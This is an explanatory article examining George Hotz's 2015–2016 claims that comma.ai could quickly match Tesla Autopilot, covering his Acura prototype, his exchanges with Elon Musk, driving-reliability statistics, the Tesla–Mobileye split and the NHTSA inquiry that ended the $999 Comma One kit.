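# George Hotz's 2015–2016 claims that comma.ai would quickly beat Tesla Autopilot

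## What Hotz promised between December 2015 and September 2016

Between December 2015 and September 2016, the American programmer George Hotz said that he and a handful of colleagues could match or beat Tesla's driver-assistance system and sell the result for about $1,000. Such a system steers, brakes or accelerates while a human stays responsible for the driving. Hotz founded comma.ai in September 2015 to build driving software that learns from recorded human driving. The company announced a product a year later and cancelled it the following month.

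Hotz was 26 when the claims began, and already well known. At 17 he had unlocked the first iPhone from AT&T, its only carrier at launch. Jonathan Zdziarski, a researcher who worked on the phone in 2007, explained in The Truth About Cars' *George Hotz and Our Self-Driving Future* (2015) that others had hacked it earlier and that Hotz's achievement was the carrier unlock. Press reports tended to overstate this by calling him the first person to hack the iPhone. Hotz then broke the protections on Sony's PlayStation 3, settled the lawsuit that followed, and worked briefly at Google, Facebook and SpaceX, according to CleanTechnica's *Geohot Takes On Tesla Autopilot From His Garage* (2015). In January 2015 he joined Vicarious, an artificial-intelligence company, where he started reading the research papers. "This stuff isn't that hard," he recalled thinking, in an interview with CNNMoney (2016).

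Autopilot's steering feature was only weeks old when Hotz set out to beat it. Tesla had sent it to customers as a software update in October 2015. Korosec wrote in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (2015) that Autopilot could steer and change lanes on highways, help with parallel parking and warn of side collisions. Electrek reported that the car had a forward camera, a radar and a ring of sonar sensors, and that Tesla charged $2,500 to activate the features. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier to much of the car industry, provided the chip that interpreted the camera's images. Hotz said on the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2019 episode *George Hotz* that the chip's output was essentially two lane lines and the position of the car ahead.

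Autopilot was a Level 2 system, meaning that the car controls steering and speed together while the driver supervises throughout. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, then used a scale from 0, where the driver does everything, to 4, where the car handles a whole trip alone. Hotz and the people writing about him used these levels inconsistently. In December 2015, Electrek described his target as level 3, while Hotz told The Truth About Cars that week that he was not aiming at Level 3. According to Electrek's *Hacker Geohot secured VC funding for his self-driving car/AI startup* (2016), by March 2016 California's motor-vehicle department had sent him a cease-and-desist letter for operating a "level-4" car, and he had replied that it was only "level-3". The system he eventually announced was Level 2 or close to it, so "self-driving" in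 his promises is best read as "what Autopilot does".

### The Acura and the case for it

In October 2015 Hotz bought a 2016 Acura ILX, a $30,000 saloon, and in about a month he had it steering itself on the highway. Ashlee Vance of Bloomberg Businessweek rode in it, and his profile of Hotz that December made the project famous.

The car had about $20,000 of added parts, including a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) on the roof, a camera at the front, a small Intel computer running Linux, and a link to the CAN bus, the network through which the car's computers exchange commands and sensor readings. Gorey noted in *George Hotz* (2015) that a gaming joystick engaged the system. Hotz told The Truth About Cars that the lidar only gathered training data and was turned off while the system was engaged, which left one camera and the radar that Acura had fitted at the factory. "The whole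 system actually used for driving is well under $1,000," he said. The camera alone cost about $575, but he planned to use six $13 cameras of the kind found in smartphones for the product. At that point he had tried phone video only on recordings, never on a moving car.

Hotz thought a computer should learn to drive from examples because the rules engineers usually wrote, such as where to stop at a sign or how far ahead to signal, would never be finished. In a later interview, Reason's *Super Hacker George Hotz*, he compared the job to finding chairs in photographs. A programmer who defines a chair as a back and four legs soon has to decide about bar stools, whereas a program trained on a million pictures with chairs and a million without needs no definition. "Driving is just what people do when they drive," he said, so he wanted to record a great many people doing it. A university blog, Responsible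 Intelligent Systems' *Hotz* (2015), linked this to the philosophical distinction between knowing facts and knowing how to do something. Few cyclists, for example, could write down how to balance, because they learned by riding.

If that is right, a small team is less handicapped than it seems, because it does not need hundreds of people to write rules and ordinary drivers can supply data from their own cars. CleanTechnica reported that Hotz's program ran to about 2,000 lines of code. The task was also narrower than the headlines suggested. Hotz told Fridman that he had wanted to clone Mobileye's chip for good lane keeping and never expected to solve full autonomy. The system would work on highways, which have lane markings and no crossings. It would also use the car's own actuators. Newer models already had electric steering that accepted commands over the CAN bus and limited how hard a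 computer could turn the wheel. Hotz kept those factory limits so that a bad command could not make the car swerve before the driver reacted. Touching the accelerator or the brake switched the system off.

Gorey pointed out that self-driving cars are supposed to eliminate human mistakes, but a program that copies people may copy their mistakes too. Hotz's approach also differed less from Tesla's than from that of companies that wrote driving rules by hand, since Tesla was already using machine learning and data from its customers' cars. In December 2015, Hotz conceded that his system could not handle heavy rain, because he had not yet taught it about windscreen wipers, and that it still needed thousands of hours of training data. He planned a simulator for emergencies.

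### The talks with Musk and the three-month claim

The earliest claim, that Hotz could build something better than Mobileye's vision system, came out of talks with Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, in 2015. Hotz says a friend introduced them, while Musk says a Tesla employee did, suggesting Hotz as a possible recruit. Both agree that Hotz made the claim and that Musk said such a system would be worth millions.

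Hotz told Fridman that he and Musk discussed a contract that would pay him $12 million if he delivered Mobileye-level performance the next day, and $1 million less for every month he took, so that after a year he would earn nothing. He left Vicarious in July 2015 hoping for such a deal. The talks failed after three months because, he told CNNMoney, Musk wanted to be free to reject the technology even if it met every requirement. IBTimes UK's *Jailbreak legend George Hotz builds self-driving car with Acura ILX Sedan* quotes the Bloomberg profile, in which Hotz complained, "I wish he didn't jerk me around for three months," and added that Musk could now have the technology for double. He was still offering that price in July 2016, when Tesla and Mobileye parted and he told Fortune (2016) that he would happily license his work to Musk.

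In emails that Hotz released, Musk wrote, "Frankly, I think you should just work at Tesla," according to Electrek, and offered a multimillion-dollar bonus that "pays out as soon as we discontinue Mobileye". Hotz replied that he was not looking for a job. He wrote, "I'll ping you when I crush Mobileye," and Musk answered "OK".

Musk gave his own version to Korosec within days of the profile. He said he had been sceptical because Mobileye had hundreds of clever engineers who had worked on the problem for years. Hotz then wanted to bet, and asked what a better system would be worth. Musk remembered answering that it would be worth millions, but that he doubted the claim. To win, Hotz would have had to show his system keeping a car in its lane for the whole of Interstate 405, the congested freeway through Los Angeles. Musk said he declined because he suspected Hotz could make the system work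 on one stretch of road, which would not show that it worked everywhere.

Other outlets reported this as a bet the two had actually made. iClarified's *iPhone Hacker George Hotz Secures Funding for Self-Driving Car Startup* (2016) called the Acura the product of a bet with Musk, and Reason said Musk claimed that Hotz "welched" on it. Musk's words to Korosec contradict both reports, since Hotz could not have welched on a bet that Musk refused. Musk's is the only first-hand account of the bet among these reports, so it deserves more weight. The sliding payment that Hotz described resembles a wager, which may be how the story began. Hotz's complaint about the changed terms rests on his word alone. Musk did not address it in the Korosec interview, and Tesla did not immediately respond to CNNMoney.

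The deadline for this claim is unclear. The email about crushing Mobileye contains no date. Musk was already scoffing at the idea of a "one-guy-and-three-months problem" in December 2015, so the three-month figure was circulating by then, but Hotz's clearest wording comes from the later Reason interview, where he said he had promised only "a better vision system than Mobileye, myself, in 3 months". He added, "And I kind of did that." He claimed less to Fridman, only the "same quality" in three months. Hotz and Musk had never agreed on a public test, and when Fridman asked how he knew, Hotz said he had driven a friend's Tesla and then his own car and found them about the same.

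### Outdriving a Model S

The December 2015 publicity also included a challenge to Tesla's car as a whole. CleanTechnica reported plans for face-offs with Tesla on the Golden Gate Bridge and on the 405. Hotz said he would release a video of the challenge "in a few months", according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot vs comma.ai* (2016), which described the aim as beating a Model S on Autopilot. Musk remembered a different test, staying in lane for the length of a freeway, which a car can pass or fail on its own. Beating a Model S requires both cars on the same road and some way of scoring them, and the reports describe no scoring.

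In April 2016 comma.ai changed the challenge, daring Musk and Tesla on Twitter to a race to build the first vehicle that could cross the Golden Gate Bridge with no human intervention. This version had a clear pass mark but no deadline, and it no longer tested whose system drove better. It would also take place on a single known road, the kind of demonstration that Tesla's *Correction to article* (2015) had already dismissed as proving little. Musk had not responded when the Deccan Herald published an interview in which Hotz sounded more modest than usual. "I think we can maybe build better self-driving cars," he said of Musk. "He can build a better rocket."

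Electrek noted that the comparison video had not appeared by then. Five months later, Lambert wrote on the same site, in *Comma.ai claims to have packaged the Tesla Autopilot* (2016), that it would be interesting to compare the finished product with Autopilot. When Fridman pressed Hotz for evidence in 2019, Hotz cited the borrowed Tesla. The video probably never came out, though that is difficult to prove.

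### A kit by the end of 2016

Hotz's most definite promise was a kit for less than $1,000 by the end of 2016. He seems to have announced the price and the deadline separately. In December 2015, several outlets reported a target price of about $1,000, but the form of the product was still open. CleanTechnica quoted a plan from the profile to sell the package to carmakers or, failing that, to sell customized cars to the public from a showroom. Gorey wrote on 17 December that Hotz had no settled plan for commercialising a complete self-driving car but did intend to sell kits. The Truth About Cars interviewed Hotz that week and reported the $1,000 goal without a date.

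The deadline first appears in reports from March 2016. Electrek, drawing on a Forbes profile that iClarified had picked up by 9 March, reported that Hotz aimed to ship a product before the end of the year and wanted it to fit at least the five most popular cars in America. On 4 April CNNMoney reported that the product would cost under $1,000, ship before the end of 2016, and be about as hard to install as IKEA furniture. Lambert wrote in September that Hotz had been promising that price and deadline since comma.ai emerged in December 2015. The reports from that December do not support this, and neither does *How Safe and Affordable Is the $999\* Comma One Semi-autonomous Driving Device?* (2016) by Tatarevic, who had interviewed Hotz at the time. Tatarevic dated only the price to the year before. March 2016 is therefore the safer date for the deadline, which means Hotz gave himself about ten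 months rather than a year.

The deadline coincided with new funding. On 4 April the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced a $3.1 million investment in comma.ai, which then had four people. Forbes had valued the company at $20 million. Chris Dixon, a partner at the firm, wrote that he had been sceptical until he tested the car and went through the deep-learning system with colleagues and friends who knew the field, as Hill reported in *George Hotz's Homegrown Autonomous Car Project Gains $3.1M In VC Funding*. His assessment was better informed than those of most journalists, but he was explaining his own firm's investment.

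At a track day for autonomous cars in late May, Hotz told The Drive (*Testing the First DIY Self-Driving Car*) that comma.ai would build "a kit that you can install in your car", and that it would make the car self-driving "for under a thousand dollars, by the end of the year". Asked whether he meant Christmas, he said, "The end of the year. Don't take away our extra days." The Drive's *Can George Hotz “Win” Self-Driving Cars?* reported that everyone else at the track, when asked whether he could get units to ordinary customers by 31 December, answered in effect "no way". It also noted that Hotz, unlike Musk, was not asking for deposits. His sales pitch was that a Tesla cost $100,000, while his kit would work on cars costing $20,000.

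### The Comma One

Hotz unveiled the kit, the Comma One, at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco on 13 September 2016. "It is fully functional. It's about on par with Tesla Autopilot," he told the audience, as Brown reported in *Comma.ai's $999 Add-On Brings Tesla Autopilot to Other Cars* (2016). As evidence, he cited a drive from Mountain View to San Francisco without touching the wheel. CNNMoney had reported in April that the same one-hour trip was the longest the system had managed.

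The hardware was priced at $999, a dollar less than promised. A $24 monthly fee to keep the device running and cover its data connection brought the total for the first year to $1,287.

The Drive's *How George Hotz's $999 Autonomous Driving Tech Actually Works* gave the fullest description of the Comma One. It was a plastic box, about the shape of a flattened video cassette, that replaced the rear-view mirror. One camera faced the road, and another faced backwards and showed the view behind on a small screen. The six cheap cameras of the December plan were gone. A single cable supplied power and connected the box to the CAN bus, where it read the car's own radar and took over the cruise-control buttons on the steering wheel. Hotz called it "a fancy cruise control." One press started steering, braking and acceleration together, and the driver could still steer while it was on.

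He was more careful about claiming parity in that interview than he had been on stage. He was comparing his product with version 7 of Autopilot and some features of version 8, which Tesla had not yet released, and he said the first units "won't be quite what Autopilot is". Tesla was also ahead in fleet learning, which means improving driving software with data sent back from customers' cars. It had more than 100,000 users, while comma.ai's recording app had just over 1,000. Hotz expected to catch up because his users sent back video and, he said, Tesla's did not.

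Unlike Autopilot, the Comma One would not change lanes, a feature Hotz called a "parlor trick". Tesla checked the next lane with short-range ultrasonic sensors, so a car doing 60 miles an hour could pull out in front of one coming up behind at 90. He thought a safe lane change needed a rear-facing radar. That was a reasonable argument for leaving the feature out, but it meant that "on par" applied only to keeping a lane and following traffic.

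The list of cars had shrunk as well. In March the goal had been to support the five best-selling models in the country. The Comma One would fit only the Acura ILX and recent Hondas with factory-fitted radar and cameras, and Hotz said it would be "Acura and Honda for a while". He still intended to deliver by the end of 2016, but in small numbers. The first units would go to testers in the San Francisco Bay Area who owned a compatible car and had earned at least 2,000 points by recording their driving with the company's app. The Drive reported no delivery date for anyone else.

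## Why Tesla and Musk said a small team could not do it

Tesla responded to the Bloomberg profile of Hotz on the day it appeared, 16 December 2015, and Musk expanded on the response in an interview published five days later. Neither disputed that Hotz's Acura could steer itself. Tesla wrote that such a car "may work as a limited demo on a known stretch of road", and that its own engineers had reached that stage two years earlier. It said the expensive part was then debugging the system over millions of miles of very different roads. Tesla thought it "extremely unlikely" that one person, or a small company without "extensive engineering validation capability", could produce an autonomous system fit for production cars.

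Tesla's spokesman, Ricardo Reyes, emailed a stronger version to Fortune that evening, calling the task "essentially impossible" (Korosec, 2015, *Tesla*). Both versions kept the condition about validation, so Tesla did not rule out success by a small company that found a way to test its product properly.

"Demoware is easy; production software is hard," Musk told Korosec. He thought a computer could learn to recognise stop signs and cyclists fairly easily, but that it was hard to handle the millions of odd situations that other drivers, roads and weather produce. He doubted that Hotz appreciated how many there were, and said Hotz's 2,000 lines of code would not cover "the 8 billion corner cases of earth".

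The jibe about code length is weak. A system that learns from examples holds most of its ability in its trained network, so the number of lines of code is a poor guide to how many situations it can handle. The variety of its training data and tests is what matters. Musk had a point there, since Hotz admitted that the Acura still needed far more driving data.

### From 99% to 99.9999%

Tesla wrote that getting a machine-learning system to be 99% correct is relatively easy, but that a car ultimately needs 99.9999%, which is "vastly more difficult". It gave the example of annual image-recognition contests, where a program identifies a dog more than 99% of the time but occasionally calls it a potted plant.

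Tesla did not explain what the percentages measured. The figures below assume that the car makes one decision a second at 70 miles an hour and that its errors are independent.

| Decisions correct | Average time between errors | Average distance between errors | Chance of an hour without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 seconds (36 errors an hour) | 1.9 miles | practically none |
| 99.9% | 17 minutes | 19 miles | 3% |
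| 99.99% | 2.8 hours | 194 miles | 70% |
| 99.999% | 28 hours | 1,940 miles | 96% |
| 99.9999% | 278 hours | 19,400 miles | 99.6% |

The best argument for Tesla's view of demonstrations is that a short drive reveals little about how often a system fails. Hotz's main demonstration, the hands-free drive to San Francisco, took about an hour. A system that makes errors a hundred times as often as Tesla's target would still get through such a drive about seven times in ten, so a passenger could not tell it from one that met the target.

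The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumed unit. At ten decisions a second, a system that is 99.9999% correct errs every 28 hours. Many errors would do no harm because the next camera image corrects them, but others persist. In May 2016 a Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry in Florida, killing its driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky, and the camera images would have continued to show white against white throughout the approach.

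If Tesla's target is measured per mile, it means one failure in a million miles, which is close to the rate at which human drivers crash. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, gives a rate for American drivers of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. Deaths are much rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also worked out how much driving it takes to prove that a car is reliable enough. To show with confidence *C* that a car has a probability *R* of completing any given mile without failure, it must drive *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*) miles with no failures. For 95% confidence, this is roughly three times the average distance between failures. Proving a rate of one error in 19,400 miles would take about 58,000 miles without an error, which a single car could cover in three and a half months of eight-hour days at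 70 miles an hour. A small team could do that, but the result would apply only to the roads it drove and the software version it tested.

The number of test miles needed grows quickly as the failures become more serious. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could establish the rates of crashes and injuries, which fits Tesla's "millions of miles". Showing that driverless cars match the human death rate would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night. Mobileye's researchers wanted driverless cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, and in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) they estimated that proving this level of safety would take about 30 billion miles.

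Tesla could not have driven such distances before releasing Autopilot either. By its own count, its customers had driven 130 million miles with the system on by the time Brown died. Tesla's advantage over Hotz was therefore its customers' cars more than its number of engineers, which helps explain why Hotz was so keen to get ordinary drivers to record their journeys.

### Whether a supervised car needs the same standard

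Tesla called the gap between 99% and 99.9999% "the true problem of autonomy". Hotz ended up promising a more modest product, a highway aid supervised by a driver. comma.ai's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* later explained why such a product could be safe with a much less reliable neural network. Openpilot is the driver-assistance software that the company went on to publish. The driver must always pay attention and be able to take over at once, and limits on steering, as in the Acura, leave time to react. The company wrote that in a Level 2 system, "doing nothing is always a safe option". A separate device between the computer and the car enforces the limits on control, so these protections do not depend on the neural network being right.

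Tesla defended Autopilot in much the same way. After Brown's death, a spokeswoman said the company had never described Autopilot as autonomous and that drivers "must be prepared to take control at all times", according to Fortune's *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016). If Autopilot was acceptable below 99.9999% because an attentive driver could take over, the same reasoning had to apply to Hotz's system.

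Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's co-founder, made a similar distinction. Once a carmaker lets the driver look at a phone, he said in Transport Topics' *Mobileye CEO Shashua Expects Growth in Self-Driving Adoption*, it can no longer blame the driver for a crash, and the time between failures must be far longer than a human's. Tesla's later products also suggest that a supervised system can sell with reliability far below that level. Shashua put the time between failures for Tesla's approach at 5 to 10 hours, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a report on his talk at the CES trade show in 2025. Assuming one decision a second, that is about 99.994% to 99.997% correct. The estimate is well short of 278 hours, though it comes from a competitor, and Tesla's system by then attempted much more than highway driving.

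Musk could reply that driver supervision fails just when the software becomes good. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagines a car that stops at only half of all stop signs, so its driver stays ready to brake. If another car stops correctly 999 times in a row, hardly any driver will be ready when it runs the thousandth sign. A driver who has stopped paying attention can need tens of seconds to grasp what is happening, and at 70 miles an hour a car covers more than 1,000 feet in ten seconds. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* also describes research showing that drivers find it harder to stay vigilant as automation becomes more reliable.

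The Florida crash is a counterexample to comma.ai's rule about doing nothing. Neither Autopilot nor the driver braked, and Autopilot did not swerve or accelerate. Limits on steering protect against sudden, wild movements, but they do not help a driver who has stopped paying attention, a risk that the US safety regulator would raise with comma.ai in October 2016. The company later responded by using a camera to watch the driver.

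The 99.9999% standard therefore suits a driverless car much better than the Comma One. The demand for long and varied testing applies to both, because without it a company cannot know which mistakes it is asking drivers to catch. Musk evidently agreed, since he was describing what Hotz would have to do to compete with Mobileye, whose business was mainly driver assistance.

### Musk's advice and his own forecast

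Musk advised Hotz to start a small company, raise money, and hire enough people for verification and validation (checking that the software meets its specification and works in real use). Years of dull bug fixing would follow. If Hotz was prepared to do that "for a few years", Musk told Korosec, "I think he would have a product that would be competitive with Mobileye." This prediction is more generous than Tesla's statement, and gives Hotz a realistic chance by about the end of the decade if comma.ai grew.

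Hotz had already founded comma.ai and had investors within four months of the interview, but the company grew more slowly. About two years after Musk's remarks, Reason's *This Hacker Is Making a Driverless Car in His Garage* still described it as operating on its original $3.1 million.

Musk was much bolder about Tesla. "I think we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years," he said, meaning around the end of 2017. Fifteen months earlier he had expected it to take five or six years. He meant level 4, the top of the regulator's scale, and said the car had to be less likely than a person to have an accident. He expected regulators to take about another year to approve it, and five or more in some places. To persuade them, Tesla would run the software in "shadow mode", recording what it would have done while a human drove, until the statistics clearly favoured the software.

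The caveats about regulators concern only permission, and Tesla missed the technical deadline. The forecast also fits poorly with Musk's case against Hotz. In the same interview, Musk described a world too messy for a quick solution and said Tesla had "all the pieces" and only had to refine them. He thought the job needed "thousands of people for two years", so he did believe Tesla's resources made the difference. But if proving safety takes hundreds of millions of miles, as Kalra and Paddock calculated, two years was optimistic even for Tesla.

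### The quarrel over Mobileye

Hotz reserved his harshest criticism for Tesla's supplier, Mobileye, calling its technology "absurd" and the company "behind the times", according to Electrek's *Musk responds to claims made by Geohot/Bloomberg about the Tesla Autopilot* (2015). Mobileye's shares fell 7.24% that day, to $39.84. Hotz contributed to the drop, but so did Andrew Left, a short seller who had published a bearish report on Mobileye in September and used the profile to promote the company as the short of the year. Mobileye's spokesman, Yonah Lloyd, replied that the company's code already used deep networks for both sensing and control, according to Image Sensors World's *Mobileye vs George Hotz* (2015).

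Tesla sided with Mobileye, calling its vision chip "the best in the world at what it does" and promising to keep using it, though Tesla did not specify for how long. Tesla also insisted that it had designed Autopilot itself, arguing that other carmakers would offer the same thing if they could buy it ready-made. Mobileye confirmed that Tesla had built features on top of its technology, including the system's ability to learn from driving. So building a better vision system than Mobileye's would not have been enough for Hotz to beat Autopilot.

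The promise held for seven months, until Shashua announced on 26 July 2016 that Mobileye would not work with Tesla beyond the EyeQ3, the chip already in Tesla's cars. Korosec (2016), in *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech*, reported his explanation that more advanced autonomy required an extremely high level of safety and that Mobileye's reputation was at stake. Musk blamed the split on Mobileye's need to support hundreds of models from older carmakers, which he said slowed it down. A source inside Tesla told Korosec that the company planned to use its own camera software. Hotz called the change a "good move".

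In September, Tesla and Mobileye began to argue in public. Mobileye's Shashua told Reuters that Tesla had been "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". According to Fortune's *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016), Tesla answered that Mobileye had learned of Tesla's in-house vision project, tried to make Tesla abandon it and pay more, and withdrew support for future hardware when Tesla refused. Mobileye then said in a securities filing that it had objected to hands-free driving since May 2015, and that Musk had promised Shashua in person that drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel. Fortune's *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling ‘Hands-Free’ Driving* (2016) noted that Reuters could not verify those exchanges.

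Both explanations are probably true in part. Shashua had cited safety and reputation in July, before Tesla accused him of using safety as a pretext. Mobileye also had little money to lose, since Tesla provided only 2% of its revenue, according to Globes' *Mobileye to end cooperation with Tesla*. But Tesla did plan to develop its own software, and Musk had offered Hotz a bonus in 2015 for work that would let Tesla drop Mobileye. Investors seemed to prefer Tesla's account. Globes' *Mobileye share battered in spat with Tesla* reported that Mobileye's shares fell 9.5% during the week of the quarrel, while Tesla's rose 5.6%.

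The split between Tesla and Mobileye gives Hotz some support. He told Roy (2016), in *Why The Tesla/Mobileye Fight Defines An Industry-Wide Schism*, that Mobileye's chip relied on hand-coded rules and was "not designed to be a self-driving car at all". Shashua agreed on the second point, saying that the EyeQ3 was for driver assistance. Roy thought Tesla and Hotz were right to bet on software that keeps learning from customers' driving, which traditional suppliers could not sell. Musk's complaint about Mobileye's pace also supports Hotz somewhat, although Musk had his own project to justify.

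Hotz also told Roy that Mobileye was "a failing company", but he was wrong. Its revenue had just grown 58% in a year. *Mobileye Under the Hood* (Shashua, 2022) reports that its annual chip shipments rose from about 6 million in 2016 to 28.1 million in 2021. Shipments were still growing slightly in the second quarter of 2026. Tesla left Mobileye because it wanted to control its own vision system, and it gave the work to its own engineers, who could learn from a fleet of customers' cars. That is little evidence of whether Hotz could have done the same work alone in three months.

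## Why the Comma One was cancelled, and what was released instead

Tesla and Musk had said the hard part of Hotz's project would be testing it. On 27 October 2016 NHTSA asked him what testing he had done, and the next day he cancelled the Comma One.

California had challenged him earlier. In December 2015, The Truth About Cars could not find Hotz or comma.ai on the state's list of companies with permits to test autonomous cars. Hotz said his lawyers considered the Acura a driver-assistance system like Tesla's, so the law did not cover it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles still sent him a cease-and-desist letter in January 2016. According to Lienert and Somerville (2016), in *Comma.ai drops self-driving device after warning from U.S. regulators*, he replied that the rules did not apply because the driver had to monitor the system constantly. They describe this as a defence of the Comma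 One, but Hotz did not announce the kit until September, so in January he must have been defending the Acura.

That argument did not always work. When Uber used it for its self-driving Volvos in December 2016, the department called the service illegal the same day, according to Quartz's *California's DMV says Uber "must cease" operating its self-driving cars* (2016). Hotz had the better case, because Uber was developing cars that would eventually need no driver.

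### What NHTSA asked

Hotz publicly defended the kit on 20 October in comma.ai's *On the safety and legality of the comma one* (2016). He wrote that it offered only lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which the 2016 and 2017 Honda Civic already had. He argued that because it did the same things better, it "should be legal everywhere the Honda systems are". He added that drivers kept all their responsibilities and that the kit had the same two safeguards as the Acura: the driver could override it instantly, and it stayed within the factory limits on the controls.

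NHTSA's top lawyer replied a week later. The agency wrote that an "aftermarket upgrade" was replacement motor vehicle equipment, which made comma.ai a manufacturer under the federal Safety Act (quoted in Tobe, 2016, *The delicate balance between brilliance, safety and arrogance*). NHTSA feared that the kit would endanger customers and other road users, and it "strongly" encouraged Hotz to delay selling it until he could ensure it was safe. The letter came with a special order, a legally binding demand for answers to 15 questions by 10 November. Hotz had to answer under oath, and he faced fines of up to $21,000 a day and possibly a court case if he did not answer.

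| Subject | Questions | What NHTSA wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| The product | 1–3 | How owners install it, what it adds to the car's existing features, and how drivers use it |
| Safe operation | 4–6 | Where and when it is safe, what testing supports this, and what comma.ai does to keep it safe |
| Effects on the car | 7–9 | Which models it supports, whether it disturbs other functions, and what it does in an unsupported car |
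| Federal standards | 10–12 | Whether the car still meets them, especially the one on rear-view mirrors |
| Sales | 13–14 | When and where sales begin, and when shipping starts |
| Anything else | 15 | Any other evidence of safety |

None of this banned the Comma One. The fines were for failing to answer, and Hotz did not have to prove by 10 November that the kit met every standard. NHTSA did warn that it could prohibit sales if it found the kit defective, according to Reuters' *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016). In June 2018, by contrast, NHTSA directed the seller of Autopilot Buddy, a gadget that fooled Tesla's check for hands on the wheel, to halt all US marketing, sales and distribution (Fortune, 2018).

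Hotz could have answered most of the questions with a manual and a list of cars. Questions 4 and 5 were harder, because NHTSA wanted to know the roads, regions, speeds, traffic, weather and times of day in which the kit was safe, what the driver had to do, and the testing or analysis behind each answer. Tatarevic, in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*, thought the test car's logs would be enough. The logs could show where the car had driven, but Kalra and Paddock's calculations show that one small team's driving reveals little about rare failures.

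The logs might also have been embarrassing. On a drive with two Reuters reporters in September, the kit lost its connection to the sensors that locate other cars, and Hotz had to leave the freeway to restart the car and reboot the device. The kit also had trouble steering onto on-ramps, so he grabbed the wheel. He blamed an "alpha build", an early prototype. NHTSA had set no pass mark, so he could have named a narrow set of conditions and described whatever testing he had done. But he would have been answering under oath, and a thin answer would have given the agency grounds to look further.

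The mirror was a more concrete problem. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 111 requires a rearview mirror, which the Comma One replaced with a small screen. Manufacturers also may not "knowingly make inoperative" any equipment installed to meet a federal standard, a rule that NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) restates. Tatarevic thought the replacement looked illegal, though he allowed that NHTSA might have accepted the screen. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* (2016) called the mirror the design's "fatal flaw", which is too strong, because comma.ai could move the device. Zaleski's *This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car* (2017) described an Acura with the company's later, phone-based device just underneath the mirror.

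### Whether an instruction to pay attention is enough

NHTSA's main objection was that some drivers would very probably use the kit "in a manner that exceeds its intended purpose", which made it "insufficient to assert" that the kit left the driver responsible. Jalopnik's *Hacker GeoHotz Kills $999 Comma One Self-Driving Car Kit* (2016) reported that the agency also worried the kit could interfere with the car's existing safety systems.

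Hotz's two safeguards did little to address this, since they work only if the driver is already paying attention. The prototype also beeped as it approached its limits, which could alert a driver who wasn't. Alex Roy, who had recently seen it in action, wrote in The Drive that no other system had a real warning of this kind. But a system can give such a warning only if it detects a problem, and Autopilot had not detected one in the Florida crash.

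Hotz had told his audience at TechCrunch Disrupt that the kit would not make a car they could nap in, but the company's slogan was "Ghostriding for the masses", according to IndustryWeek's *NHTSA Scared This Self-Driving Entrepreneur Off the Road* (2016). Ghost riding is the stunt of climbing out of a moving car and letting it roll on without a driver. The slogan weakened any argument that misuse was entirely the customer's fault.

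The objection could also apply to established carmakers, many of which used the same disclaimer, as Lienert and Somerville pointed out. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, wrote in Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016) that this part of the letter must be "very scary for Tesla". But Tesla had gone further than a disclaimer by then. After an update in September 2016, Autopilot disengaged if the driver ignored three warnings to hold the wheel, while Hotz's blog post described no comparable safeguard.

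### Rival explanations of the cancellation

Hotz announced the cancellation in three tweets from Shenzhen, China. "First time I hear from them and they open with threats," he wrote of NHTSA, adding that the agency had not attempted a dialogue. He said he would rather build technology than deal with "regulators and lawyers", and that comma.ai would explore "other products and markets". *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit* (Crowe, 2016) reports that the company also complained that NHTSA had never asked for a test drive. A month later, Hotz complained that he had been given only ten days to supply a user manual, under oath, for a product he was not yet selling (Electrek, 2016). The ten-day figure is correct if only working days are counted.

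The threats were real but routine. NHTSA (2021) set a deadline in a special order to Tesla and mentioned fines of up to $22,992 a day. In a 2023 order about how Autopilot monitors drivers, it raised the maximum to $26,315 and warned Tesla that failure to answer could lead to a civil action. Jalopnik's *The Feds Were Right To Question The Safety* argued that asking a company to explain itself was an attempt at dialogue. NHTSA's spokesman, Bryan Thomas, said that "Mr. Hotz's decision to cancel the product is his own". It is less clear why the agency wrote when it did. It had published guidelines on automated vehicles in September, after Joshua Brown's death, and Hotz's post a month later practically invited a reply. But when Rich Jones requested its records on comma.ai under the Freedom of Information Act, NHTSA said it could find none, not even the letter Hotz had already made public.

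Tatarevic thought Hotz could have answered everything in a day and had let his ego get in the way. A day seems too short for sworn answers about safety, which any sensible company would show to a lawyer. Two weeks was tight but probably feasible, and Hotz could have asked for more time.

Templeton was more worried about the rest of the industry. He thought Autopilot and similar systems would never have got started under such scrutiny, which favours big companies with testing and compliance departments. He also feared for driving systems that rely on neural networks, because engineers can correct a network's mistake without knowing how they did it or whether the correction will work elsewhere. He asked readers to choose between a conventional program they fully understand, with one safety incident every 100,000 miles, and a network they barely understand, with one every 150,000 miles. The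 network might well be the better choice.

Templeton's point about small companies is a good one, and he conceded that NHTSA had reason to ask about the mirror. But NHTSA asked about testing and safe conditions, so a company with the better network he described could have answered with its mileage and incident record, without explaining how the network made decisions. comma.ai's difficulty was that it had no comparable record. Tesla also received special orders, and they did not drive Autopilot off the market.

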